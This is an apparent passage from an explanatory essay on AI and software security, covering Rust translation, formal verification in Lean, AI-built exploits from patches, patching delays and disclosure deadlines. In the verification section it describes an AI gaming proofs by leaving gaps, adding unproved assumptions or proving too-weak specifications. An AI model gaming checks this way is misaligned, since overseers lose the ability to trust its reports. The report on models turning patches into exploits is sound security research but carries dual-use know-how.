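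Android's old C and C++ code also became safer. Another commenter on Hacker News cites a Google finding from September 2024 that five-year-old Android code had 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If the rate of decline is constant, people find and fix about half of the remaining flaws every 1.7 years. OpenBSD's flaws declined in the same way, but more slowly.

Teams should therefore use memory-safe languages for new code before they replace old code. Suppose new C code has one flaw per thousand lines and a team has time to write 100,000 lines of Rust. Using Rust for new features would avoid about 100 flaws, while replacing five-year-old C would remove only about 14.

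This calculation assumes that engineers' time is scarce. If AI can translate old code for 31 cents a line, a company may be able to do both. The decline was also measured in a system that many people search for flaws. A library that nobody has examined closely may have kept most of its flaws, and even well-searched code can have more left than its age implies, as Firefox did. The best targets for translation are therefore old libraries that handle data from untrusted sources and have had little scrutiny, which is close to IFP's list.

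### What a rewrite can lose

Old programs are full of odd-looking lines that programmers added after something went wrong. The AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga objects that a rewrite throws away the lessons in those lines. Programmers have long had the same worry, and Willison recalls that Joel Spolsky, a well-known writer on software, warned in 2000 against rewriting large programs from scratch.

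A literal translation avoids much of this loss. Bun's port kept the structure of the original so closely that it reproduced the indexing mistake. But a literal translation of C code also tends to keep its raw pointers. Reboot removed every raw pointer by reorganizing the programs, and its translations failed 8 to 38 percent of the hidden tests. Garriga's objection therefore applies most strongly to the translations that would improve security most. Sumner's compromise is to translate literally first and then remove unsafe code in small steps, running the tests each time. This seems sensible, though a project gets only part of the benefit on the day it switches.

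Maintenance is another worry. A volunteer who has looked after a C library for twenty years may not know Rust, and IFP quotes an estimate that C++ programmers outnumber Rust programmers a thousand to one. Sumner replies that anyone who understood Bun's Zig code will understand the Rust version. At Google, Rust changes spend 25 percent less time in review than C and C++ changes, and engineers have to undo them a quarter as often. These results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to volunteers, because Google pays its engineers to learn Rust.

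If a maintainer refuses the translation, someone else has to publish it as a separate project, and every later fix to the C version then needs a matching fix in Rust. IFP proposes involving maintainers from the start and giving them tools and documentation. The main obstacle may be their lack of time, since reviewing a complete replacement for a library is far more work than reading the bug reports they already struggle with.

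Translation can also introduce new vulnerabilities. Most of Bun's regressions didn't affect security, but the same kind of mistake in a password check could let anyone in. A project can reduce the risk by running the old and new versions on the same millions of inputs and investigating every difference or, more ambitiously, by having a computer prove that the two behave alike. IFP also points out that AI systems tend to be better at judging work than at producing it, but the results for AI-written patches are a reason for caution.

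Finally, a translated library has to reach the products and devices that contain the old one, and some of those can't be updated.

### What memory safety leaves open

Anthropic's public list of CVEs gives a rough idea of how many flaws a complete translation would remove. On 2 November 2026 it had 95 entries, which break down as follows:

| Kind of flaw | Entries |
|---|---|
| Writing outside the intended memory | 45 |
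| Using or freeing memory already given back | 15 |
| Reading outside the intended memory | 5 |
| Unclear, but probably memory errors | 3 |
| Weak encryption, or failure to check certificates and signatures | 9 |
| Injected queries, commands or other code | 6 |
| Bypassed logins and permissions | 5 |
| Other logic errors, such as opening the wrong file | 5 |
| Endless loops and runaway recursion | 2 |

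About seven in ten of the 95 findings on Anthropic's public list are memory errors, which matches IFP's figure for C and C++ code. The match is partly a coincidence, because the list isn't representative of software in general. Anthropic chose which projects to scan, many of them are in C or C++, and four projects account for 44 of the findings. Memory errors are also the easiest flaws for an AI system to prove, because sanitizers catch them. The list leaves out findings that Anthropic and the maintainers haven't made public. In Android, where much of the new code is memory-safe, less than 20 percent of vulnerabilities are now memory errors.

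One of the use-after-free entries is in a Rust file in Suricata, a network monitoring program. Safe Rust doesn't allow that error, so the cause was almost certainly unsafe code or memory that the file shares with C.

Ten entries are rated critical, the highest severity, and four of those are not memory errors. One was the login bypass in Rocket.Chat, which let a stranger become an administrator. Another let anyone read the database of the publishing program Ghost, and a third let attackers run their own code through Twig, a tool for building web pages. All three programs were already written in memory-safe languages. The fourth was in wolfSSL, which is written in C. It let an attacker forge any website's certificate, and a perfect translation into Rust would have accepted the same forgeries.

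## Can software be proved correct, and would proof stop attacks?

Formal verification can check any behavior that people can define precisely, so it could have caught the certificate flaw in wolfSSL, which a Rust translation would have kept. Verifying a few thousand lines of code used to take years of expert work. AI has made proofs much easier to write, so more of the difficulty now lies in deciding exactly what to prove.

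### One small function

Here is a repair for the picture program, written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. The function takes the caption length stated in the file and returns the number of characters to copy:

```lean
-- the code
def copyLength (stated : Nat) : Nat :=
  if stated ≤ 100 then stated else 100

-- the specification
theorem copyLength_fits (stated : Nat) : copyLength stated ≤ 100 := by
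  -- the proof
  unfold copyLength
  split
  · assumption
  · exact Nat.le_refl 100
```

The specification is that the function never returns more than 100, whatever number the file states. The proof has a case for each of the two branches of the `if`. If the stated length is at most 100, the function returns it unchanged. Otherwise, it returns exactly 100. A tester could try a million lengths and miss the one that fails, but the proof covers every possible length.

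A small program, the checker, then tests every step of the proof against the basic rules of logic, whoever wrote it. If an AI model makes up an invalid step, the checker rejects it. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) can therefore use AI to prove cryptographic code correct without having to trust the AI. The checker might have bugs too, but several programmers have written independent versions, including ones in C++ and Rust (Lean, 2026), and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

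It also doesn't matter whether anyone can read the proof. In November 2026 an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean's developers had run it through the checker by the next day.

An AI can still cheat by changing what has to be proved. Lean lets a programmer leave a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, or add an unproved assumption, so someone has to make sure that the finished proof does neither. Even then, the proof doesn't show that the specification is any good. A version of `copyLength` that always returned 0 would satisfy the theorem above, but every caption would disappear. Also requiring that lengths up to 100 come back unchanged would rule that version out.

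An AI that writes both the specification and the proof can therefore succeed by proving something too weak to matter. People can safely skip the proof but have to read the specification. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) says he worked this way when he directed AI agents whose work ranged from application code down to a processor design, in five weeks. He reviewed the statements and designs, and no human reviewed the proofs.

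### Three systems from before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is a very small operating-system core that controls which programs can use which memory and which can send each other messages. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, the human-readable form of machine instructions. They proved that the C code always behaves as specified. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long, about 27 lines for each line of code. The whole project, including design and new tools, took about 25 person-years.

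This first proof left out the assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code, and it assumed that the compiler and the processor worked correctly. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain that the team later proved that the machine code matches the C code, so they no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct. The team also proved that, on a correctly configured system, no program can read or change another's data without permission.

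CompCert is a verified compiler for C. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) puts the work at 6 person-years and 100,000 lines of proof, eight times the length of the compiler. The proof guarantees that the machine code does what the source code says, assuming that CompCert's formal descriptions of C and of the processor's instructions are right. Early testing found thousands of bugs in ordinary compilers but none in the parts of CompCert that the proof covers. However, CompCert doesn't fix mistakes in the source code, so if a programmer forgets to check a password, the compiled program won't check it.

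The most direct test against attackers came from HACMS, a program run by DARPA, the agency behind the AI Cyber Challenge. In 2013 DARPA's professional attackers broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Engineers then rebuilt its software. In February 2017 the attackers tried again while the helicopter was in flight, and DARPA was confident enough to have two test pilots on board.

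The attackers had all the code and documentation, and the engineers gave them full control of the software that ran the camera. The attackers also used a virus on a USB stick. They compromised some subsystems but couldn't affect the safe operation of the helicopter.

Most of the helicopter's software had no proof of correctness. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes how Boeing's engineers split the mission computer into compartments and ran them on seL4, which kept them apart. The camera ran ordinary Linux, which the engineers expected to contain flaws. An attacker who took over the camera could send false images to the software that managed the mission, but couldn't reach the encryption keys or send commands to the flight computer.

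The design assumed that the cryptography was sound and that nobody would jam the radio, and the argument from seL4's theorems to the safety of the whole aircraft was partly informal. One failed attack also doesn't rule out a better one succeeding. But the attackers had taken over the original helicopter, and this time they failed despite starting from inside, which is good evidence that a small verified core can contain break-ins elsewhere. Work of this kind has continued, and in 2025 Collins Aerospace reported completing a first integration of seL4 into its own mission software.

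### How much cheaper AI has made proofs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave AI models specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that they met those specifications. In September 2025, the models solved 82.2 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2 percent in Verus and 26.8 percent in Lean. *AlgoVeri* (2026) explains that Dafny and Verus, which works on Rust code, pass much of the reasoning to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to find more of the steps itself. Lean scores have since risen a lot. Logical Intelligence claims that its *Aleph Prover* scored 100 percent on Verina, another test made up of single functions, and 94 percent on 100 tasks from real software, though these are the company's own figures.

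Whole programs are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) gave AI agents 43 Lean projects based on real software and 90 minutes for each. The best agent, which ran GPT-5.5, proved 87 percent of the individual requirements but finished only 27 projects, and every model failed on the same ten projects. Newer models would probably do better, and the same models might too with more time. But even the programs that agents finished were small. GPT-5.5 typically wrote 65 lines of code and over 1,000 lines of proof. In a few cases, agents made the proof easier by replacing a fast algorithm with a simpler, slower one.

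In longer projects with human guidance, AI has proved much more:

- *xv6.* *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes the verification of this small operating-system kernel, originally written for teaching. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000. The researchers also wrote 6,058 prompts, many as short as a request to finish one proof, but some settling questions of design. Their own time is not part of the $3,000.
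- *Security software for small devices.* *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates that AI agents made verified code of this kind 20 to 40 times cheaper.
- *CompCert.* AI agents moved the compiler and its proof into Lean in six weeks, according to *CompCert4Lean* (2026). They had the original proof to work from, so this doesn't mean that six weeks would have been enough to create it.

The largest result so far came in November 2026, when Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaProof Code system had verified the main cryptographic code of the messaging app Signal in four weeks. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote the proofs and human experts reviewed every specification. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, about 1.2 million lines of the proof concern the protocol's mathematics,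 and another 5.3 million connect that mathematics to individual machine instructions. Most of the proof therefore shows that the real program matches the design, which people would once have found too tedious to prove at this scale.

The theorems show that the code keeps messages private, authenticates the people talking and limits the damage if someone briefly compromises a device. Libnanews' *Signal* points out that they assume the lowest-level encryption operations are correct and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions being right. They also don't cover the whole app, so an attacker who takes over the phone can read the screen. Tom's Hardware therefore goes too far in concluding that Signal is safe. DeepMind has not disclosed the cost, and it acknowledged that Signal's own earlier verification work had helped, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies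 part of Signal protocol*.

All of this is tiny compared with Linux or a major browser, which each have tens of millions of lines of code. At seL4's rate, 30 million lines would take about 86,000 person-years. If AI cut the work by a factor of 40, it would still take about 2,200 person-years, which a few governments could fund. But that estimate is optimistic, because seL4's designers kept it small and simple so that they could prove it correct. Large programs also have more parts that affect one another, and somebody would have to specify what all 30 million lines should do.

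AI is also producing unverified code quickly. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. De Moura, who created Lean, said in February that AI could not yet prove such a compiler correct.

### Proving the wrong thing

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, an AI agent put two fields in the wrong order while writing the step that derives encryption keys for a remote-login program like OpenSSH. Every proof passed, and the program completed its first exchange with OpenSSH, but the first encrypted message failed. The specification must have either omitted the order or contained the same mistake.

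A specification can also be true and useful but leave out what an attacker would do. AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression component, in Lean and proved it correct. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). But an attacker can send the decompressor a file that no compressor made, and the theorem doesn't cover such files.

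A post on kirancodes.me describes an attempt to break the verified version using Claude and a fuzzer. The attempt found no bad memory reads in the code that Lean generated, which is impressive for a component of this kind, but it did find two bugs. One let an attacker make the program unavailable because of a missing specification, according to the post as quoted by jmason.ie (2026).

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much specifications matter in ordinary programming. The researchers wrote formal specifications for 500 real problems in open-source Python projects and had Claude Opus 4.8 fix the problems. About a quarter of the patches that passed every test were still wrong for some input. Giving the model a correct specification raised its success rate from 85 to 95 percent, but having it write its own didn't improve the rate.

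Ma and colleagues report that only 56 percent of the specifications the model wrote passed an audit, and their breakdown by outcome implies that fewer than half did. Most of the bad ones covered only part of what the code should do. It is easy to leave something out. In one of the 500 problems, a charting program was cutting off part of a graph because it had calculated the wrong boundaries. A specification could require every point to lie inside the boundaries, but a box that was far too large would still pass. The specification also has to require each side of the box to touch a point.

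Researchers have good ways to catch such gaps. Ma and colleagues deliberately wrote wrong versions of each program and checked that the specification ruled them out. DeepMind put two previously fixed bugs back into Signal's code, and its system proved both versions insecure. Testing a program against an independent one, as with OpenSSH, catches mistakes that the code and its specification share. AI can also do much of the drafting. *SpecAgent* (2026) produced specifications for about 62 cents a program, though its test programs were probably much simpler than a certificate reader that took people five months to specify and verify.

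Another option is to prove something narrower, such as that a program never writes outside its memory. That proof requires almost no knowledge of what the program is for, and it rules out the largest group of flaws on Anthropic's list. Proving that a login can't be bypassed requires more of that knowledge, because somebody has to specify who may log in.

### Flaws outside the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs in three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers, even though all three had machine-checked proofs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

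One of the eleven bugs resembled Log4Shell. A user could put a line break and a second command inside the name of a piece of data, and the server would run that command. The verified code correctly handled the commands it received, but the layer in front of it had parsed the user's text incorrectly. One of the tool bugs was more worrying because it could make the verifier approve incorrect programs if the verifier was interrupted at the wrong moment.

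The study is also strong evidence for verification. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the systems and found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, though such protocols are hard to get right. The faulty connecting parts were usually only a few hundred lines long, so people can test them thoroughly. The team's own testing tool detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Another option is to extend the proof to the machine code, as DeepMind did with Signal.

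The other bug in the verified zlib followed the same pattern nine years later. It was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

Hardware can break a proof's assumptions too, and the best-known examples are Spectre and Rowhammer. Spectre exploits the way processors predict what a program will do next. A processor may predict that a caption's stated length will pass the check and start reading past the end of the caption before the check is finished. It then discards the results, but traces remain in its fast temporary memory, and an attacker can use tiny differences in timing to work out what it read. In Rowhammer, the attacker accesses one row of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in the next row. This could change a password file even if a proof shows that no program writes to it.

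Researchers can include more of the hardware in the proof. The xv6 project modelled a processor's behavior in detail, and DeepMind's agents did something similar for the chips that run Signal. But these models usually cover what each instruction does, not how long it takes or what happens to the electrical charge in the memory. seL4's confidentiality proof explicitly excludes timing leaks. Engineers have to deal with these separately, for example by clearing temporary memory when the processor switches between programs, which slows the machine down.

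This limitation matters most for systems that run strangers' code, such as cloud servers and web browsers. An attacker who can only send a picture file usually finds either attack much harder to use. Proof would therefore still leave most remote attackers with far fewer ways in.

### When the code changes

A proof applies to one version of a program. Changing a function may break proofs that depend on it throughout the project, as happened to some of the agents in the Vero test.

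Proofs can fail even when the code stays the same. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes memory-copying code that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the newest version of the proving tool searched for proofs differently and could no longer complete this one. Ochem expected the repair to take several days, kept putting it off, and finally gave it to an AI agent. He works for AdaCore, which sells proving tools, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

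AI-written proofs might need repair more often than human-written ones. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) compared human and AI proofs of the same 813 small theorems. The AI agent's proofs were shorter, typically 12 lines instead of 17, but relied more on the automatic solver for difficult arithmetic. The solver can run out of time on a large problem, so a proof that barely passes today may fail after an update.

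A broken proof is easy to notice, and developers can keep using the old version of the software, which is still verified, until they have repaired the proof for the new one. *RAIN* (2026) explains that simple automatic repairs fail when a proof needs a new idea. AI agents can look for that idea, so maintaining a proof is becoming easier, as is writing the first one. The upkeep is still a good reason to start with code that seldom changes.

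### Which software to prove first

*Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argued that computers should eventually run only code that comes with a proof that it meets human requirements. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking it is easy, so people could use powerful AI to write software without trusting the AI. No attacker, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible.

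New companies are pursuing the software part of this idea. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that one of them, co-founded by the Stanford professor Clark Barrett, hopes to use Lean to verify the world's software. The main objections he gives are that software is much messier than mathematics, that someone has to specify what each application should do, and that designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use it. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) notes that disagreement about whether proof is practical outside a few expensive projects is much older than AI.

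Tegmark and Omohundro are right about the mathematics, but an attacker can get around a valid proof by finding one false assumption, and a very capable attacker is the most likely to find one. Bugs around verified code show that such assumptions exist, and the one Spectre exploited went unnoticed for years. Still, it is much harder for an attacker to find a flaw in a few hundred lines of connecting code than in millions of lines of ordinary software. The objection that proof costs too much has also become much weaker since 2025, though the objection about specifications has not.

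Cryptography is the best place to start. The code is fairly small, changes slowly and protects many other programs. Published standards already define what most of it should do, so nobody has to invent the specification. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers turn a standard into a formal specification and prove that the Rust code follows it.

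The small cores that keep programs apart come next. They include seL4 and the software that separates customers on a cloud server. Proving one of these cores correct can limit the damage from flaws in all the unverified code running on top of it, as it did in the helicopter. This probably gives the most protection per line of proof, but replacing the core of an existing system takes more work than replacing a cryptographic component.

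Programs that read files and messages from strangers are also good candidates for proof, especially those that handle common formats such as pictures, certificates and compressed archives. Proving that such a program is memory-safe and limits its use of time and memory would be useful even without a full specification of the format.

Proofs for most of a browser or office suite should wait. The features change every few weeks, and for many of them the code is the only complete description of what the program should do.

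## How long do machines stay exposed after a fix exists?

Whether maintainers patch a program, translate it or prove it correct, somebody has to install the new version. A machine still running the old version keeps the flaw. It may be in more danger than before, because attackers can learn from the new version what was wrong with the old one.

### How a patch gives the flaw away

Anyone who compares the picture program's old code with the patched code will see the new length check and can conclude that the old version had none. Security researchers call this patch diffing. An attacker only has to read the change if the software is open source, but for closed software such as Windows they have to compare two compiled programs, which is harder because most of the names that explain the code are gone.

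Turning a fix into a working exploit used to require scarce experts and often took them weeks. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much AI has shortened the time it takes to turn a patch into an exploit. They gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs in web pages, and 21 for the Windows kernel. The model built working exploits from eight of the Firefox patches in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. It also built eight from the Windows patches, for a total of $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each. The researchers gave no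 cost for the Firefox exploits.

Mozilla adds fixes to its public source code before it releases the updated browser. For these 18 patches the median gap was 19 days, so an attacker with such a model could have had an exploit more than two weeks before the fix was available to users.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Xiao and colleagues told the model which changes were security fixes, whereas an attacker watching Mozilla's code would have to identify them. The model attacked the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. The Windows exploits give full control of a machine only to an attacker who can already run programs on it. Anthropic's public models did much worse at the time. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 4.8 built two Firefox exploits and none for Windows, though newer models have probably narrowed that gap.

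Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed Windows through 13 of them, and it gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely". This should worry companies that decide which patches can wait.

### The attackers' clock

Whether a machine gets its patch in time depends on how soon the first attack follows the flaw's disclosure and how soon the patch is installed after its release.

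Two widely quoted figures for how quickly attackers exploit flaws differ because the companies behind them measured different things. Mandiant, which Google owns, puts the average time to exploit a flaw at about minus seven days for 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026.

Mandiant measures the time from a patch's release to the first known attack. It includes zero-days, which are attacked before a patch exists and so count as negative numbers. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average was 63 days in 2018, minus one in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025. The dates are often rough. For many of the 138 flaws from 2023 that Mandiant measured, the first attack had no public date or was dated only to a month or quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*.

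Some patches can still come in time even when the average is negative. In the 2023 data, attackers first used 70 percent of the flaws as zero-days. Suppose attackers first used seven flaws 30 days before the patch and three flaws 47 days after it. The average would be about minus seven days, but anyone who patched within six weeks would have been safe from attacks on the last three.

Patching also matters after a zero-day attack, because more attackers usually follow. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server in 2025 before a patch existed, and three more did so after Microsoft released one.

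VulnCheck measures from the publication of a flaw's CVE to the earliest evidence that someone has exploited it. Its figures cover all 495 flaws for which such evidence first appeared in the first half of 2026, however old the flaw was:

| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of the CVE | 116 | 23% |
| Within the next 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| Later in the first year | 156 | 32% |
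| After more than a year | 148 | 30% |

If a patch was available on the day the CVE was published, installing it within a month would have protected a machine before the first known attack for about six in ten of these flaws. The true share is probably lower, because attacks can go unnoticed for a long time.

The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, so attackers seem to be getting faster. But the share of flaws with evidence of exploitation by the day their CVE was published also fell, from 29 to 23 percent. The security company Rapid7 found a median of only five days, down from 8.5, but it measured the time until flaws reached a list of those known to be exploited, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. VulnCheck's list is much broader, and a third of its new entries were flaws in website management systems, many of them in WordPress add-ons.

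These figures reflect little of what AI can now do with a patch. Mandiant's figures cover 2025, and in *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) does not consider that a year when breaches resulted directly from AI. VulnCheck's figures end in June 2026, the month Xiao and colleagues published their test.

### The defenders' clock

The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the 13,000 organisations it studied took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. They had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38 percent. CyberScoop reports that Verizon blames the number of flaws, which often leaves organisations without enough time to patch them all. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws.

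Some of Verizon's data came from the security company Qualys, which counts each flaw on each machine separately. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35 percent of these machine-level flaws were still open 28 days after CISA had added them to its list in 2025, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Around 9 percent, or about 47 million cases, showed no sign of being fixed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build exploits from public clues before projects release their fixes. Qualys's records suggest how many machines an attacker using such agents would find unpatched.

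Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it. That is compatible with Verizon's 43 days, because a company can patch most of its computers within nine days and still need six weeks to reach the last one. The nine-day figure probably leaves out machines that are still unpatched.

Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines install a patch every 30 days. After 30 days half are still exposed, after 60 days a quarter, and after 90 days an eighth. The share still exposed after t days is (1/2)^(t/30). Out of a million machines, nearly 16,000 would still be vulnerable after six months.

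If defenders patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days, an attacker who needs 30 days to build an exploit will find half the machines unpatched, while one who needs a single day will find 98 percent unpatched. To reduce that share to half, defenders would have to patch 30 times as fast, fixing half of the remaining machines every day.

Real patching starts faster than this model predicts but leaves more unpatched in the end. Qualys's figure of 35 percent still open after 28 days corresponds to halving about every 18 days. At that pace, only 1 percent would still be open after four months, but the actual share is 9 percent.

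### Why installation takes so long

Any patch can break a working system. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* describes a study by the security company Tuskira that gives examples. Fixing a memory error can alter a program's timing, a stricter check may reject data the program used to accept, and updating one component can force a company to update several others. Companies therefore test patches before installing them, which commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary software components and longer for embedded or regulated ones.

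Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between the private report of an open-source flaw and a company installing the fix. Tuskira sells help with this problem and added up the time for each step to get its estimate, but the testing times alone make a delay of several weeks unsurprising.

Many patches also take effect only after a restart, which may mean stopping work when the machine is a hospital's server or a factory's control system. Even Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating companies' computers automatically, takes about seven days to offer a patch to 90 percent of devices and forces a restart only on day 11, according to Xiao and colleagues.

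Copies of the same component cause further delay. Tuskira found that a single flaw in ImageMagick can end up in 18 or more packages, each of which needs its own update. Log4Shell has persisted much as the Cyber Safety Review Board predicted, and Orca Security reports that 46 percent of the organisations it studied were still exposed to it years after the fix.

Organizations can't install every fix at once, so they have to choose which to install first. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let lower-risk ones wait. VulnCheck reports that the deadline can be as short as three days, depending on factors such as whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether the machine can be reached from the internet.

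Companies can best choose what to patch first by using what they know about their own machines. Tuskira gives an invented example in which a critical flaw seems to affect all 1,200 of a company's nginx web servers. Only some of them contain the faulty module, have it switched on and use the vulnerable settings. Of those, three are open to the public internet without another layer of protection, so the company can patch those three today and test the patch properly for the rest. Guessing which flaws are too difficult to exploit is riskier, as the Windows test showed.

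Waiting a little before updating can also be safer, because attackers sometimes slip malicious code into a new version of a component, as in the Shai-Hulud attacks. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organisations use some third-party components within a day of their release, which may be before anyone has noticed any malicious code.

### Fixed in the code but missing from the release

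Some users stay exposed even though they install every update immediately. Many projects keep a main copy of the code, where programmers do their daily work, and separate copies for the versions that people use. A fix in the main copy reaches users of an existing version only if someone backports it, which means adding it to that version's copy too.

Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, looked for security fixes that maintainers made in the main copy of their code but left out of the latest release. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, he said his results were "in the thousands" and included serious flaws in well-known projects. The number comes from large-scale scanning, so it may include false alarms.

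The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Nisimi found that the description of the change often named the related security advisory, so an attacker could spot the gap as easily as he did. He blames the manual work of backporting. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, small projects tend to put features first, and some projects had set up automatic backporting but didn't use it or hadn't noticed it was failing.

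These gaps are worse for users than slow installation, because users have nothing to install. But they should be among the easiest problems in this field to fix, because the patch already exists and an AI system that can find the gap can also propose adding the patch to the release.

### Software that updates itself

Browsers avoid most of these delays. Firefox downloads updates in the background and needs only a restart to finish. Mozilla has also moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which shortens the time a fix is visible in the source code before users can get it. Phones update much the same way for as long as the manufacturer supports them.

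Self-updating software can also deliver many fixes at once. Willison (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, who sees a chance for defenders to "win, decisively" after his team's experience with Mythos Preview. Firefox users received fixes for the 271 flaws from that work in one update. If the same flaws were spread across 50 business programs, a company would have to test and install 50 updates. Holley's optimism is reasonable for browsers, but not for the other software a company runs.

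Self-updating works partly because one organisation controls the whole product and can test it as a unit. A hospital that runs programs from 30 suppliers can't easily test them all together. It could still let more of the programs update automatically, starting with those that can be reached from the internet and can fail for an hour without hurting anyone.

### Should finders wait 30 days or 90?

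The people who find a flaw also affect how soon attackers can use it, because they decide when to publish it. Anthropic's deadline for serious flaws drops from 90 days to 30 for reports the company sends on or after 1 January 2027.

Anthropic will also shorten the time it waits after a patch is available before publishing full technical details. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) generally sets this wait at 45 days, to give users time to install the patch. It will fall to 30 days, the same as at Project Zero, Google's team that looks for software flaws. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic will agree on longer timelines for critical infrastructure and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. The new policy doesn't cover findings that no human has reviewed. Flaws that attackers are already using keep their seven-day deadline.

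Anthropic's main reason for a disclosure deadline shorter than 90 days is that different people are increasingly finding the same flaws independently. If an attacker finds a flaw 20 days after it was reported to the vendor, a 90-day deadline can leave users open to attack for another 70 days without warning. A shorter deadline may also make companies with large engineering teams act sooner.

The argument against is that some maintainers won't finish in time, and everyone who uses their software will then be exposed sooner. Most of the reports Anthropic had sent to open-source maintainers by May 2026 still had no known patch in November. In June, the Atlantic Council urged AI companies to show restraint and build more support around open-source projects. Anthropic sends a suggested patch where it can, and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch of reports.

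The shorter wait after a patch is easier to justify. If half of the remaining machines update every 30 days, the details will come out when 50 percent are still exposed instead of 35 percent. Releasing them earlier helps less capable attackers, but those with a strong model don't need the details. Mythos Preview built its Firefox exploits from the code changes without seeing the published advisories.

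Before a patch exists, attackers have no code change to study, so secrecy still protects users from anyone who hasn't found the flaw independently. Suppose attackers would find ten of 100 flaws between day 30 and day 90. A 30-day disclosure deadline could prevent attacks on those ten if maintainers meet it. But if maintainers miss it for 20 flaws that they would have fixed by day 90, publication reveals all 20 to attackers, who would have found only ten on their own.

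The 30-day deadline is therefore a good rule for well-staffed companies but risky for volunteers, at least until they get more help. Anthropic has been flexible so far. It held back a number of serious reports after their 90 days had run out, and has now given the maintainers 30 more days before it publishes them.

### Does mass patching make things worse first?

Publishing a patch protects the machines that install it but endangers the rest, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the patch. The danger outweighs the protection for longer when machines update slowly and when attackers would have known about few of the flaws otherwise.

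Suppose attackers already know a tenth of the flaws that defenders are about to patch. Before the patches come out, every machine is open to attack through that tenth. Afterwards, attackers can learn about all the flaws, but fewer machines have them each day. The overall danger returns to its earlier level when only a tenth of the machines are still unpatched. The table shows when this happens with slow and fast updating.

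| Flaws attackers would have known anyway | Half of the rest update every 30 days | Half of the rest update every 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 days | 2 days |
| 10% | 100 days | 7 days |
| 1% | 199 days | 13 days |

Making up for the extra danger in the meantime takes longer. In the 10 percent row, it takes about 14 months with slow updating and one month with fast updating.

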